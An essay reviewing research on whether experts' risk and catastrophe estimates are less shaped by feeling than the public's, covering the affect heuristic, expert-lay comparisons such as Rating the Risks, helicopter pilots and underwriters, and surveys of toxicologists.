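# Are experts' estimates of catastrophe less influenced by feeling than the public's?

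## What would make a catastrophe estimate affect-laden?

Research on risk perception, the study of how people judge dangers, took shape in the late 1970s, when psychologists asked members of the public to rate long lists of hazards and looked for what the ratings had in common. In those early studies, as Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) recount in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, the strongest influence on how risky the public judged a hazard to be was dread, which researchers measure by asking people how frightening they find the hazard. Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, held that experts relied instead on mortality statistics and similar data, and that the public's reliance on outrage was the main reason the two groups disagreed. Many people still assume something similar about experts. Machine learning researchers have now given survey-takers their probabilities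 for human extinction from AI, and it is natural to read those figures as the product of analysis, even though this hazard has no mortality statistics.

Suppose two people both put the chance that some new technology will wipe out humanity at 10%. Anna multiplied the chances of three steps: 50% that anyone builds the dangerous version, 40% that it then escapes control, and 50% that nobody regains control in time. Ben read a description of the end of the world, slept badly, and found that 10% felt about right. Each has stated a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Simply calling Anna's credence analytic and Ben's emotional would be too simple.

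If the technology frightens Anna, alarm may have raised her 40% input from 20%, and without it her product would have been 5%. Ben may have taken his 10% from someone careful and then slept badly because of it, in which case his fear didn't affect the number. Neither Anna's arithmetic nor Ben's bad night is enough to tell whether feeling influenced the estimate. We would need to know what each of them would have said in a different state of mind. From here on, an estimate is affect-laden if it would have been different had the person felt differently but known the same facts. Such an estimate need not be high or wrong.

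Affect is a felt sense that something is good or bad. It is often faint and not always conscious. Slovic and colleagues call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and ask readers to notice how quickly a feeling comes with the word "treasure" or the word "hate". Dread is an intense form of affect, while an engineer's mild fondness for their own field is a form that is much easier to overlook. Asking Anna whether feeling influenced her 40% estimate therefore wouldn't settle the question, because she may not know.

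Because this definition holds the facts fixed, it misses one way that feeling can influence an estimate. Finucane, Alhakami and others who work on affect follow the psychologist Robert Zajonc in thinking that a feeling often comes first and then steers what a person attends to. Someone who took fright at a technology ten years ago may have spent the decade reading about its failures. Her estimate today could follow coolly from what she has read, and a calmer person who had read the same things would agree with her, but she chose that reading because she was frightened. The definition is still the right place to start, because experiments can test for affect in this sense, but an estimate that is "not affect-laden" by this definition may still have been shaped by feeling.

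### Fear of the thing, and a bad day

Fear can also be entirely independent of credence. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) collected evidence that fear depends heavily on how vividly a person can picture an outcome and hardly at all on changes in its probability. People with phobias often know that there is little to fear. A nervous flyer can give the correct odds of a crash and still take the train. Her fear changes what she does but not her estimate, so strong dread does not by itself show that an estimate is affect-laden. *Risk as Feelings* is mostly about behaviour of this kind, but it also holds that feelings in turn influence people's assessments of risk, which is the claim that matters for Anna and Ben.

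Psychologists distinguish integral affect, which comes from the thing being judged, from incidental affect, which comes from something else. Unease about nuclear reactors is integral when someone is rating the risk of reactors, while a bad mood from a quarrel at breakfast is incidental. Incidental affect can also change risk judgments. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for floods, disease and other causes of death than people who had read happy ones. The influence of incidental affect shrinks or disappears when people attribute their mood to its real source.

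It is less clear how much particular emotions matter, beyond good and bad moods. One theory holds that each emotion affects how people judge the future in its own way, so fear should make them more pessimistic about risks in general. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three well-known experiments behind the theory with 780 Americans. The predictions held for optimism overall and for optimism about positive and ambiguous events, but failed for negative events, which include catastrophes. We can therefore infer rather little about a forecaster's extinction estimate from knowing that she is a fearful person.

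Integral affect is a bigger concern than mood when comparing experts with the public. Moods vary between people and from day to day, so in a large survey they should mostly cancel out unless something has upset everybody at once. If a whole profession shares a liking for a technology, surveying more of its members will not remove the effect of that liking.

### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental short-cut in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by consulting their overall feeling about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes how it is supposed to work. Experience attaches good and bad feelings to a person's images of, say, nuclear power. When someone asks her how risky nuclear power is, the question is hard, so she consults the general impression those feelings have left instead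 of weighing evidence. If the impression is bad, she answers "very risky". If she is then asked how beneficial nuclear power is, she consults the same impression and answers "not very".

People therefore tend to rate the things they judge riskier as less beneficial, a pattern called the inverse relation. This seems odd because risk and benefit are different properties. Among the technologies a society permits, they should, if anything, rise together, since something both dangerous and useless would not stay legal for long.

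An inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit doesn't by itself show that people are using the affect heuristic, though it is often treated as a signature of it. A person might weigh risk against benefit and report the net result whichever she is asked about. She might also take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Group averages are even weaker evidence. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had Swedish adults rate 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. The correlation between average risk and benefit ratings was −0.85 when the same people rated both, and −0.86 when one group rated only risk and another only benefit. Skagerlund and colleagues rightly took this as a sign that the pattern is stable, but they also warned against drawing strong conclusions from it about what goes on in individuals. Their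 caution is justified because nobody in the split groups rated both, so the correlation there can only reflect views of the activities that the two groups already shared, whatever the source of those views.

Finucane and colleagues wanted stronger evidence of causation, so they changed what people read. They asked 219 students at the University of Oregon (the paper also gives the number as 213) to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short passage about only the risks or only the benefits of each technology and rated it again. The passage on the high benefits of nuclear power, for example, explained that it does not use up fossil fuels or depend on imported oil, and did not mention accidents or waste. If people judge risk from a general impression of a technology, this passage should improve that impression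 and lower their risk ratings. The ratings should not change if people judge risk by thinking only about risk.

Judged risk fell, on average, for all three technologies. Information about risk also changed judged benefit. After people read a passage on the good safety record of nuclear power, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Telling people that benefits were low did not reliably raise judged risk, and for nuclear power and food preservatives the averages went against the prediction.

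The effect was real, but it was also less consistent than the averages suggest. A passage shifted the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

The paper's other experiment tested the effect of time pressure. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 hazards. Half could take as long as they liked, and half had 5.2 seconds per item before the computer started beeping. People in a hurry have less time for analysis, so they should rely more on feeling, and the inverse relation between risk and benefit should grow stronger. The average correlation across participants was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71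 and 0.07, respectively.

Slovic and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original paper, later said that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure. That is fair for the comparison across people. But the comparison within each person's own ratings bears most directly on how an individual judges, and there the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that Finucane and colleagues said only approached significance. Besides giving feeling more influence, time pressure may simply push people towards answers that look consistent. The time-pressure experiment is therefore suggestive, and the argument has to rely mainly on the reading experiment.

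### The replication

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) reran the reading experiment with the original passages and 1,552 participants, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance and, unlike the original analysis, used a statistical model that allowed for each person having rated three technologies. They did not repeat the clock experiment.

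| What the passage claimed | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but low benefit again failed to raise judged risk, which if anything fell slightly. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning that benefits are low may be too dull to evoke much feeling, or that people are partly aware that useless things are rarely very dangerous.

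So the effect is robust, but Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor the original team showed that affect produces it. They measured participants' passing moods in the American sample and found the inverse relation somewhat stronger among people in a better mood, but they did not measure how anyone's feeling about nuclear power changed between the two ratings. Some of the results also have a good explanation that doesn't involve emotion. A reader who learns that a technology is safe and closely regulated could infer that serious people think it worth the trouble, and raise her benefit rating for that reason.

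The result for the high-benefit passage is harder to explain away, because independence from imported oil is no reason to expect fewer accidents. It is also the most relevant result for catastrophe estimates, because the rating that changed was risk. But participants rated risk on a scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky" and did not estimate a probability. Slovic and colleagues think affect also serves as a cue for probabilities, which is plausible, but a drop of 0.62 on a ten-point scale can't be converted into a number of percentage points off Anna's 10%.

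### Four comparisons

Claims that experts are less influenced by feeling than the public usually combine four separate comparisons: how high each group's estimates are, what predicts them, how much they change when researchers manipulate people's feelings, and how accurate they are.

The easiest way to look for the influence of feeling on an estimate is to check what predicts the estimate. If people's ratings of dread predict their risk judgments better than the death toll does, that is some reason to suspect that feeling shaped the judgments. But the correlation would look the same if the judgments had caused the dread, and people who have good grounds for thinking something dangerous usually do come to dread it.

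The method closest to the definition is an experiment in which researchers change how people feel, keep what they know as constant as possible, and check whether their estimates change. The reading experiment kept knowledge only partly constant, because its passages supplied facts, though about an attribute other than the one being estimated. Changing people's mood supplies no facts about the hazard, but it tests incidental affect, which is feeling unrelated to the hazard. A specialist whose estimate is unchanged by a sad story may still be influenced by attachment to her own field.

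Checking an estimate's accuracy requires outcomes, which meteorologists get daily and forecasters of human extinction will never get. Accuracy is also separate from feeling, since a frightened person can be right and someone with no feelings about a reactor can misread its safety record.

A lower estimate isn't necessarily less influenced by feeling, though people usually compare the levels first and assume that it is. Suppose an engineer and her neighbour know the same facts about a new technology, and each would put the chance of disaster at 10% if they had no feelings about it. The neighbour finds it creepy and says 14%. The engineer has spent a happy career on it and says 2%. Feeling has moved the neighbour's estimate by four percentage points and the engineer's by eight, yet the engineer's will pass for sober expert judgment. The numbers are invented, but the high-benefit passage also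 lowered risk judgments, within a few minutes, among people with no stake in nuclear power. Professional training doesn't obviously prevent this, since Slovic and colleagues report the same inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit among British toxicologists rating chemicals. An expert-lay gap, meaning a difference between specialists' and non-specialists' ratings of the same hazard, could therefore come from dread on one side, fondness on the other, or differences in knowledge that have nothing to do with feeling.

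## Do experts and the public rate risks differently?

The idea that experts rate risks by the death toll while the public rates them by dread comes largely from one comparison, which included only 15 experts. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published it in 1979 as *Rating the Risks*. They compared a mixed group of professional risk analysts with three lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), university students, and members of the Active Club (a community-service organisation for business and professional people). Everyone rated the same 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, mountain climbing, handguns and nuclear power.

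Participants ranked the items by riskiness, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky as the safest. They were asked to judge the risk of dying across American society as a whole, according to the instructions quoted in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009). The experts thought nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing were much less risky than the lay groups did, but thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier.

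For 25 of the items, the researchers found technical estimates of how many Americans died from each one every year. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, compared with 0.62 for the League, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the Active Club. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures share, so annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% in the public's. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that, for the experts, risk simply meant annual deaths.

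When rating nuclear power, the public seems to have thought mostly about the worst case. The researchers had asked people how many deaths to expect in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment from 1975, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the coming year. Anyone who thinks a bad year could kill 100,000 people has a reason to call reactors risky, whether or not reactors frighten them. But disasters play only a small role in most of the 30 activities, so worst cases can't explain the whole gap.

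### From nine qualities to a dread factor

Participants also rated each hazard on nine qualities, including whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, whether it can kill many people at once, how much dread it evokes and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people who choose to run a risk typically know it well and have some control over it.

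Factor analysis summarises such overlapping ratings. One group's average ratings can be set out in a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each of the nine qualities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used a version called principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between hazards. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. Rotation then adjusts the weights so that each quality counts heavily towards one sum and little towards the other, which makes the sums easier to name. Two of these sums, or factors, were enough to represent all nine qualities, and they looked the same in every group. Researchers usually call these factors dread and uncertainty, and researchers found the same two when they repeated the work with a varied group of Americans almost 40 years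 later.

The dread factor combines ratings of how much people dread a hazard with ratings of how deadly and how catastrophic they think it is. The latter are at least partly beliefs about facts, so a hazard can score high because people think it would kill many people, not only because they fear it.

The League's and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years (the multiple correlation was 0.95). The experts' risk ratings had no relation to any of the nine qualities, even though the experts had rated those qualities much as everyone else had. Nuclear power came out at or near the bad end of all nine, so the experts seem to have recognised it as a dreaded technology without letting that raise their risk ratings. This is the best evidence in the study for the view that experts'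 estimates are less influenced by feeling.

I think the close match between experts' risk ratings and death tolls supports less than people have claimed, mainly because the experts could have known the death tolls. Someone who has seen the mortality tables can rate the risk of dying from motor vehicles from memory, which leaves little for feeling to influence. The statistics also made an effect of dread hard to detect. Deaths accounted for 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings. If dread had explained all of the remaining 15%, and had been unrelated to deaths, its correlation with the ratings would have been about 0.39, just above the 0.36 or so needed to pass the usual test of significance with 30 hazards. The result therefore does limit dread to a small role, but only for hazards with death tolls that were mostly on record.

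Where there was no record, the researchers compared ratings with estimates that were themselves partly expert opinion. They described the estimates for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants as based on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. An expert whose rating matched such an estimate was agreeing with other experts, and they could all have been wrong.

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, has been the most persistent critic of this research. In *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (2004), he objects that the sample was tiny (he puts it at 12) and that no group of risk analysts could have had expertise in everything from reactors to mountain climbing. He also objects to averaging a group's ratings, which removes most of the disagreement within the group and so makes whatever predicts the averages look more powerful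 than it is for any one person. Sjöberg reports that the share of variation explained by the standard qualities fell from about 70% to 20% when researchers used individuals' raw ratings. That 20% may be too low, because in *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) the standard factors explained individual participants' ratings better than earlier work had suggested. Even so, knowing that nuclear power is widely dreaded is much more useful for predicting that the public as a whole will rate it as risky than for predicting which members of the public will.

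Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein were more cautious about experts than their later reputation suggests. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), they argued that experts who have to go beyond their data may be as overconfident as anybody else. They had shown experienced car mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with several major branches missing, and the mechanics were almost as bad as laypeople at noticing how much it left out. In another study they describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it.

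An official review of the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, though the reviewers couldn't tell by how much. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that neither side of the nuclear debate clearly had the more accurate view. Vivid images of disaster can inflate the public's fears, but experts can fail to think of ways a system could break.

### Nine studies and their flaws

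In the two decades that followed, researchers compared the public with other specialists. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) lists studies of toxicologists, nuclear specialists, ecologists, computer experts facing the millennium bug, and safety managers in the British oil and gas industry. In most of them, the experts rated the risks lower than the public did. James Flynn and colleagues, for instance, reported in 1993 that experts and the public saw the risks of radioactive waste radically differently.

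Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine comparisons of expert and public judgements that existed at the time. They found little empirical evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately.

In most of the nine studies, the researchers never checked anyone's ratings against outcomes. They also tended to take expertise for granted. Rowe and Wright point out that people may call someone an expert because of her role, without anybody having tested her judgment.

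Most of the studies did report differences, but Rowe and Wright objected that the studies couldn't show that expertise caused them. Age, sex, education, social class and culture all correlate with how risky people think things are, and none of the studies had matched its experts and laypeople on them. Several gave few or no demographic details, although their experts were probably older, better educated, more often male and closer to the industry in question. Such imbalances can be large. In a later Dutch study of the millennium bug, which Thomson and colleagues describe, 93% of the computer experts were men, compared with 63% of the public, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. The experts were also ten years younger on average.

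*Rating the Risks* shows signs of the same problem. The League of Women Voters and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items, but the Active Club ranked it eighth and thought pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other lay groups did. The club's members were business and professional people with no special training in risk, so they seem to have disagreed with other laypeople on these items for reasons unrelated to expertise. Some of those reasons could also have separated the experts from the public.

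Matching the groups would not fully solve the problem, though. As Thomson and colleagues acknowledge, computer experts are typically young, educated men, so a study that recruited only experts who resembled the general public would have unusual experts. Matching on education is a particular problem because education is partly how people become experts. If a toxicologist's degree changed how she thinks about chemicals, comparing her only with people who have similar degrees might remove some of the difference the study was meant to measure.

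I think Rowe and Wright showed that the case for an effect of expertise was weak, but the effect could still be real. Finding out required better studies, and two followed within a few years.

### Underwriters

Life insurance underwriters assess how likely applicants are to die and what to charge for cover, so they have as much reason as any profession to know about causes of death. The psychologist James Shanteau suggested studying them in 1978. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) did so in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, which compared underwriters with university students.

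Wright and colleagues changed the question as well as the experts. They asked about frequencies instead of how risky each life-threatening event was, because they wanted to avoid the word "risk", which people may read other qualities into. Some questions were about the chance of dying from a condition, and others were about the chance of dying from it if you already have it.

Risk has several formal definitions, including the worst possible outcome and the average expected loss (Bostrom, *Risk Perceptions*, 1997). Suppose one hazard reliably kills 100 people a year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. The second is ten times less risky by expected loss, at an average of 10 deaths a year, but 10,000 times worse by worst outcome. Two calm people who agree on these facts could therefore still rank the hazards in opposite orders. Bostrom also describes a 1981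 study by Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, who concluded that both experts and laypeople may sometimes base their risk ratings mainly on fatality rates, though laypeople also gave weight to catastrophic potential.

The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures. Both groups were quite good at ranking events by likelihood, but they overestimated both the overall chance of dying from a condition and the chance of dying among people who have it. They also underestimated how many times more common one cause of death was than another.

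This pattern can be explained without feeling. People who are unsure about numbers tend to bunch their answers together, and small changes in wording can shift those answers greatly. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a study in which people estimated that influenza killed 393 of every 100,000 people who caught it. Others were told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and were asked how many of them die. Their answers worked out at 6 per 100,000. If the underwriters had similar trouble turning what they knew into absolute numbers, their professional knowledge would have helped them less than one might expect.

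I suspect the gap in *Rating the Risks* was partly due to the meaning of "risk", since it shrank when the question was about deaths. But Wright and colleagues also used different experts, hazards and comparison group, so we can't say how much of the change came from the question. The underwriter study also measured accuracy rather than the influence of feeling.

### Helicopter pilots

Thomson and colleagues came closer to the matched comparison that Rowe and Wright wanted. They recruited 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours and the trainees an average of 55. Age was the one thing the researchers couldn't match, since the pilots were in their late twenties or older and the trainees were 22 to 24.

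Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The pilots gave significantly lower ratings to the first five in this table. The groups didn't differ significantly on the other eight, two of which are in the table.

| Incident | Pilots' average rating | Trainees' average rating | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric system failure | 29.6 | 49.8 | 0% |
| Bird strike | 30.3 | 46.3 | 0% |
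| Lightning strike | 48.5 | 68.9 | 0% |
| Main rotor blade failure | 60.4 | 76.9 | 2.5% |
| Hydraulic system failure | 49.4 | 60.2 | 7.4% |
| Power loss | 77.6 | 72.4 | 3.7% |
| Hitting a wire, water or the ground in low flight | 81.0 | 82.0 | 11.1% |

The pilots' ratings followed the actual frequencies of the incidents more closely than the trainees' did. The average correlation was 0.29 for pilots and −0.04 for trainees. The 0.29 isn't comparable to the 0.92 in *Rating the Risks*, because Thomson and colleagues calculated a correlation for each pilot and then averaged them, whereas *Rating the Risks* averaged the ratings first. The incident record was also small (the published percentages fit a total of just 81 incidents), so an entry of 0% for lightning doesn't mean that lightning is harmless.

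The correlation was also low because, among equally common incidents, pilots gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone. They were apparently considering probability and consequences together, and informal conversations with experienced pilots supported this. So the claim that experts equate risk with frequency doesn't hold even for pilots, whose lives depend on judging risk well.

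Thomson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of the trainees' errors. Instructors discuss every possible cause of an accident about equally, even extremely rare ones, so trainees hear about bird strikes as often as about much more common incidents. Since their own training, experienced pilots have read many accident reports, which the army sends to every unit, and have had years to notice what does and doesn't happen. The field therefore has fairly high learnability, meaning that its experts get data and feedback that can improve their judgments. Expertise should be most useful in fields like this.

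The researchers also looked at which qualities predicted each group's ratings. Trainees' ratings tended to go with human factors such as stress and crew coordination, while pilots' ratings tended to go with features of the task such as altitude and flying at night. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because it rests on selecting from 15 possible predictors with data from only a few dozen people. "Stress" here meant how much stress would affect the outcome of an incident, and none of the 15 qualities was dread, so we can't tell from the study whether the experienced pilots were less frightened or whether fear had less influence on their ratings.

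### Same structure, lower level

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg claims that experts' risk perceptions have the same structure and level as the public's, except when experts are responsible for managing the risk. They then rate it as drastically smaller than the public does.

The level of the ratings is how high they are, and their structure is what they depend on. If people who distrust science give higher ratings, and this is equally true among experts and the public, the two groups' ratings have the same structure in that respect, even if experts give lower ratings because they trust science more. The distinction matters here because the standard view, that only laypeople's ratings depend on dread, is mainly a claim about structure.

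Sjöberg's survey of attitudes to gene technology in Sweden included 469 members of the public and 49 experts. The experts were much more positive about gene technology throughout, but their attitudes and risk perceptions were related to each other in much the same way as the public's. This is evidence against a fundamental difference in how the two groups think, although 49 people is a small number for comparing the structure of opinions, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result also fits Sjöberg's general rule only if the experts count as responsible for gene technology as well as knowledgeable about it. The same people are usually both, which makes the rule hard to test.

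Sjöberg doesn't think feeling has much influence on the public, so he doesn't conclude from experts' resemblance to the public that feeling influences experts too. In the gene technology survey, dread was a very weak predictor of risk ratings, and emotion in general played a marginal role. The better predictors were whether people thought gene technology interferes with nature, whether they thought it morally valuable, and whether they trusted science. He thinks people's reactions come from ideological conviction. He objects that affect researchers measured attitudes, which were already known to be related to perceived risk, and called them emotions.

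I think part of this dispute is about what "affect" means. If it means strong emotion, Sjöberg's results are a serious problem for the view that affect drives risk ratings. But affect can also be faint, and it is hard to see how someone could be convinced that gene technology is morally wrong without feeling any. The rest of the dispute is about causes, which surveys like his or those he criticises can't settle.

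### Why would experts rate their own hazards lower?

The simplest explanation for experts' lower risk ratings is that experts know more. An engineer may give a lower estimate for a reactor because she understands safety systems that the public has overlooked. However, if knowledge were the whole explanation, experts should sometimes give higher ratings than the public, because the public also overlooks dangers.

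Experts and the public sometimes rate risks differently. The experts in *Rating the Risks* thought X-rays and surgery were riskier than laypeople did. Bostrom describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, while polls from around the same time found the public much less worried about indoor air pollution and more worried about chemical waste and water pollution. Michael Slimak's 2003 dissertation includes a table of ecological risk ratings by 291 members of the public and 148 risk experts, reprinted in Project Learning Tree's classroom worksheet *Things Aren't Always What They Seem*. The experts rated commercial fishing as riskier than the public did (3.59 against 3.06) and hunting and sport fishing as less risky (1.97 against 2.76). Both differences were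 significant, but the difference for genetically modified organisms was not.

This is probably the best evidence that there is a real gap and that knowledge accounts for some of it. Neither the public's dread of technology nor experts' fondness for their own fields would explain why the public was less worried than experts about radon or commercial fishing. The pilots' results also suggest that knowledge plays a part. They gave lower ratings than the trainees mostly to incidents that were rare in the records, and their average ratings were slightly higher for four of the 13 incidents. If flying for a living had simply made them complacent, we would expect them to have given lower ratings to all the incidents.

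Yet knowledge isn't enough to explain why scientists disagree with each other. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, whose 1993 survey Bostrom summarises, found that life scientists thought nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and that scientists at universities tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants. Knowledge might explain the difference between fields, since biologists presumably know more about what radiation does to cells, but it less obviously explains the difference between universities and business. Employment could affect scientists' judgments by giving them a stake in the answer, or scientists who were already comfortable with nuclear power could have been more willing to work for business. We can't tell from a single survey which explanation is right.

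Sjöberg himself suggests that experts give lower ratings because they are responsible for the risks. This is psychologically plausible, since it would be difficult to run a plant every day while believing that it might kill thousands of people. But responsibility doesn't always go with lower ratings. In the British oil and gas study that George Wright and colleagues published in 2000, safety managers' perceptions of risk were more similar to the public's than different. Thomson and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the hazards were less extreme. Sjöberg also mentions that Swedish local politicians who specialised in managing risks had attitudes quite similar to the public's. And the Environmental Protection Agency's experts put radon near the top, even though the agency is responsible for dealing with it.

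Distinguishing between those who produce a hazard and those who guard against it could reconcile these findings. A company that runs a reactor looks bad if the reactor is dangerous, whereas a regulator or safety manager has less to do if there is no danger. Responsibility could then push experts' estimates up or down depending on their job, and Sjöberg's rule would apply mainly to those who build or operate the technology. This is my suggestion, and I don't know of a study that has tested it directly.

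Self-selection would produce a similar pattern even if the job had no effect. People who find nuclear power horrifying rarely train as nuclear engineers, so nuclear engineers would be calmer about it than the public from the start. This applies less to the pilots, because the trainees had also chosen to fly. But the experienced pilots are the ones who stayed, so anyone who quit after a year because they decided helicopters were too dangerous would be missing from the sample.

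Familiarity is the explanation that is hardest to separate from knowledge, because the two build up together. Someone who has worked beside a hazard for 20 years without an accident has learned something about the risk, but if accidents are rare, she has learned much less than she feels she has. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, about 98% of people who work there for 20 years will never see one. Nearly all of them would have had the same reassuring experience if the chance had been 1 in 10,000. *Facts vs. Fears* makes a similar observation about bad drivers, who repeatedly speed and tailgate without crashing and conclude that they are unusually skilful.

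The pilots showed a hint of this. Thomson and colleagues gave everyone five scenarios, each with a cautious and a risky option, such as whether to overload a helicopter at nightfall to evacuate four injured people after an earthquake. Among pilots and trainees combined, those with more flying hours tended to choose more of the risky options, with a correlation of 0.42. The researchers think this might reflect overconfidence. It might equally reflect skill, since an experienced pilot may be able to land an overloaded helicopter that a trainee would crash. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow trainees through their careers and check whether their willingness to take risks rose faster than their ability to survive them.

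## Do toxicologists' feelings about chemicals shape their risk judgments?

Toxicology, the study of how substances harm living things, rests on the principle that the dose makes the poison. Any substance can do harm in a large enough amount, so whether a chemical is dangerous depends on how much of it someone has swallowed or breathed in. This makes toxicologists useful to study, because anyone who judges chemicals by dose should mostly ignore a trace of benzene, even though it would probably worry someone who judges them by how nasty they seem.

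Between 1988 and 1994, researchers gave similar questionnaires to toxicologists in three countries. In the United States, *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) compared 150 toxicologists, who replied out of 490 written to, with 1,506 members of the public surveyed by telephone. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, of whom 312 completed the questionnaire, but had no public sample of its own.

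The toxicologists paid far more attention to dose than the public did. More than 80% of those in Canada and 91% of those in Britain rejected the false claim that anyone exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day. Fewer than half of the Portland residents did, and fewer than a quarter of people in a national American sample. Neil and colleagues also asked about a chemical that gives a person a 1 in 10 million chance of cancer over a lifetime. About 30% of the public did not agree that this risk was too small to worry about, although it would cause about one cancer if 10 million people were exposed to it.

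Members of the public seemed to treat carcinogens like germs, as if any contact could cause harm. Yet they recognised that dose matters for prescription drugs, so they understood the principle but didn't apply it to other chemicals. The affect heuristic would explain this, since people generally like medicines and dislike pesticides. But experience could also explain it, since medicines come with a stated dose and a warning about exceeding it, and almost nobody has encountered pesticide residues in that way.

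### Lower ratings, and less worry

For 36 of 38 hazards, Canadian toxicologists were also less likely than the Canadian public to say "high risk." *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports a later survey, from 2004, in which 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists rated 30 hazards from 1 (almost no health risk) to 4 (high risk). The experts' average was 2.68 and the public's was 3.02. The two groups ranked the hazards similarly (rank correlation 0.74), though the experts gave higher ratings than the public to smoking, obesity, physical inactivity, poverty and natural health products.

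Toxicologists rate some substances as much riskier than others. *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), by STATS and George Mason University, analysed complete answers from 937 members of the American toxicologists' society. Of these, 89% rated smoking tobacco as high risk, compared with 37% for mercury, 9% for bisphenol A, a chemical in hard plastics that was then alarming parents, and 3% for Teflon. A general warmth towards chemicals would not easily explain such a wide spread.

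Krewski and colleagues also asked people how much they worried about particular risks, which comes closer to measuring feeling than a risk rating does. Experts and the public gave their own risk of heart disease the same average rating (2.63), but the experts worried about it less (2.11 against 2.33). Experts rated mobile phones as much less risky to Canadians than the public did (1.97 against 2.51), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they worried about them. So for these two risks, the difference in worry between the groups didn't match the difference in their risk ratings.

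None of this shows whether feeling shaped the toxicologists' judgments. Their training is about dose, so we would expect a large gap between them and the public even if neither group had any feelings about chemicals. Comparing toxicologists with each other is more informative, because they share much of that training.

### Employer, sex and worldview

Most of what toxicologists know about human risks comes from experiments on animals, and they disagree about how informative those experiments are. All three surveys included a question about whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Toxicologists who worked in industry were the least likely to agree.

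| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The British gap could be due to chance, since it compares about 116 people in industry with 82 in universities, but it is in the same direction as the others. The British survey also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without mentioning cancer. 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of those in universities. Industry toxicologists therefore trusted animal tests more than university toxicologists did in general, but less when the tests found cancer. The American survey found the same reversal, and Neil and colleagues called the tendency an affiliation bias.

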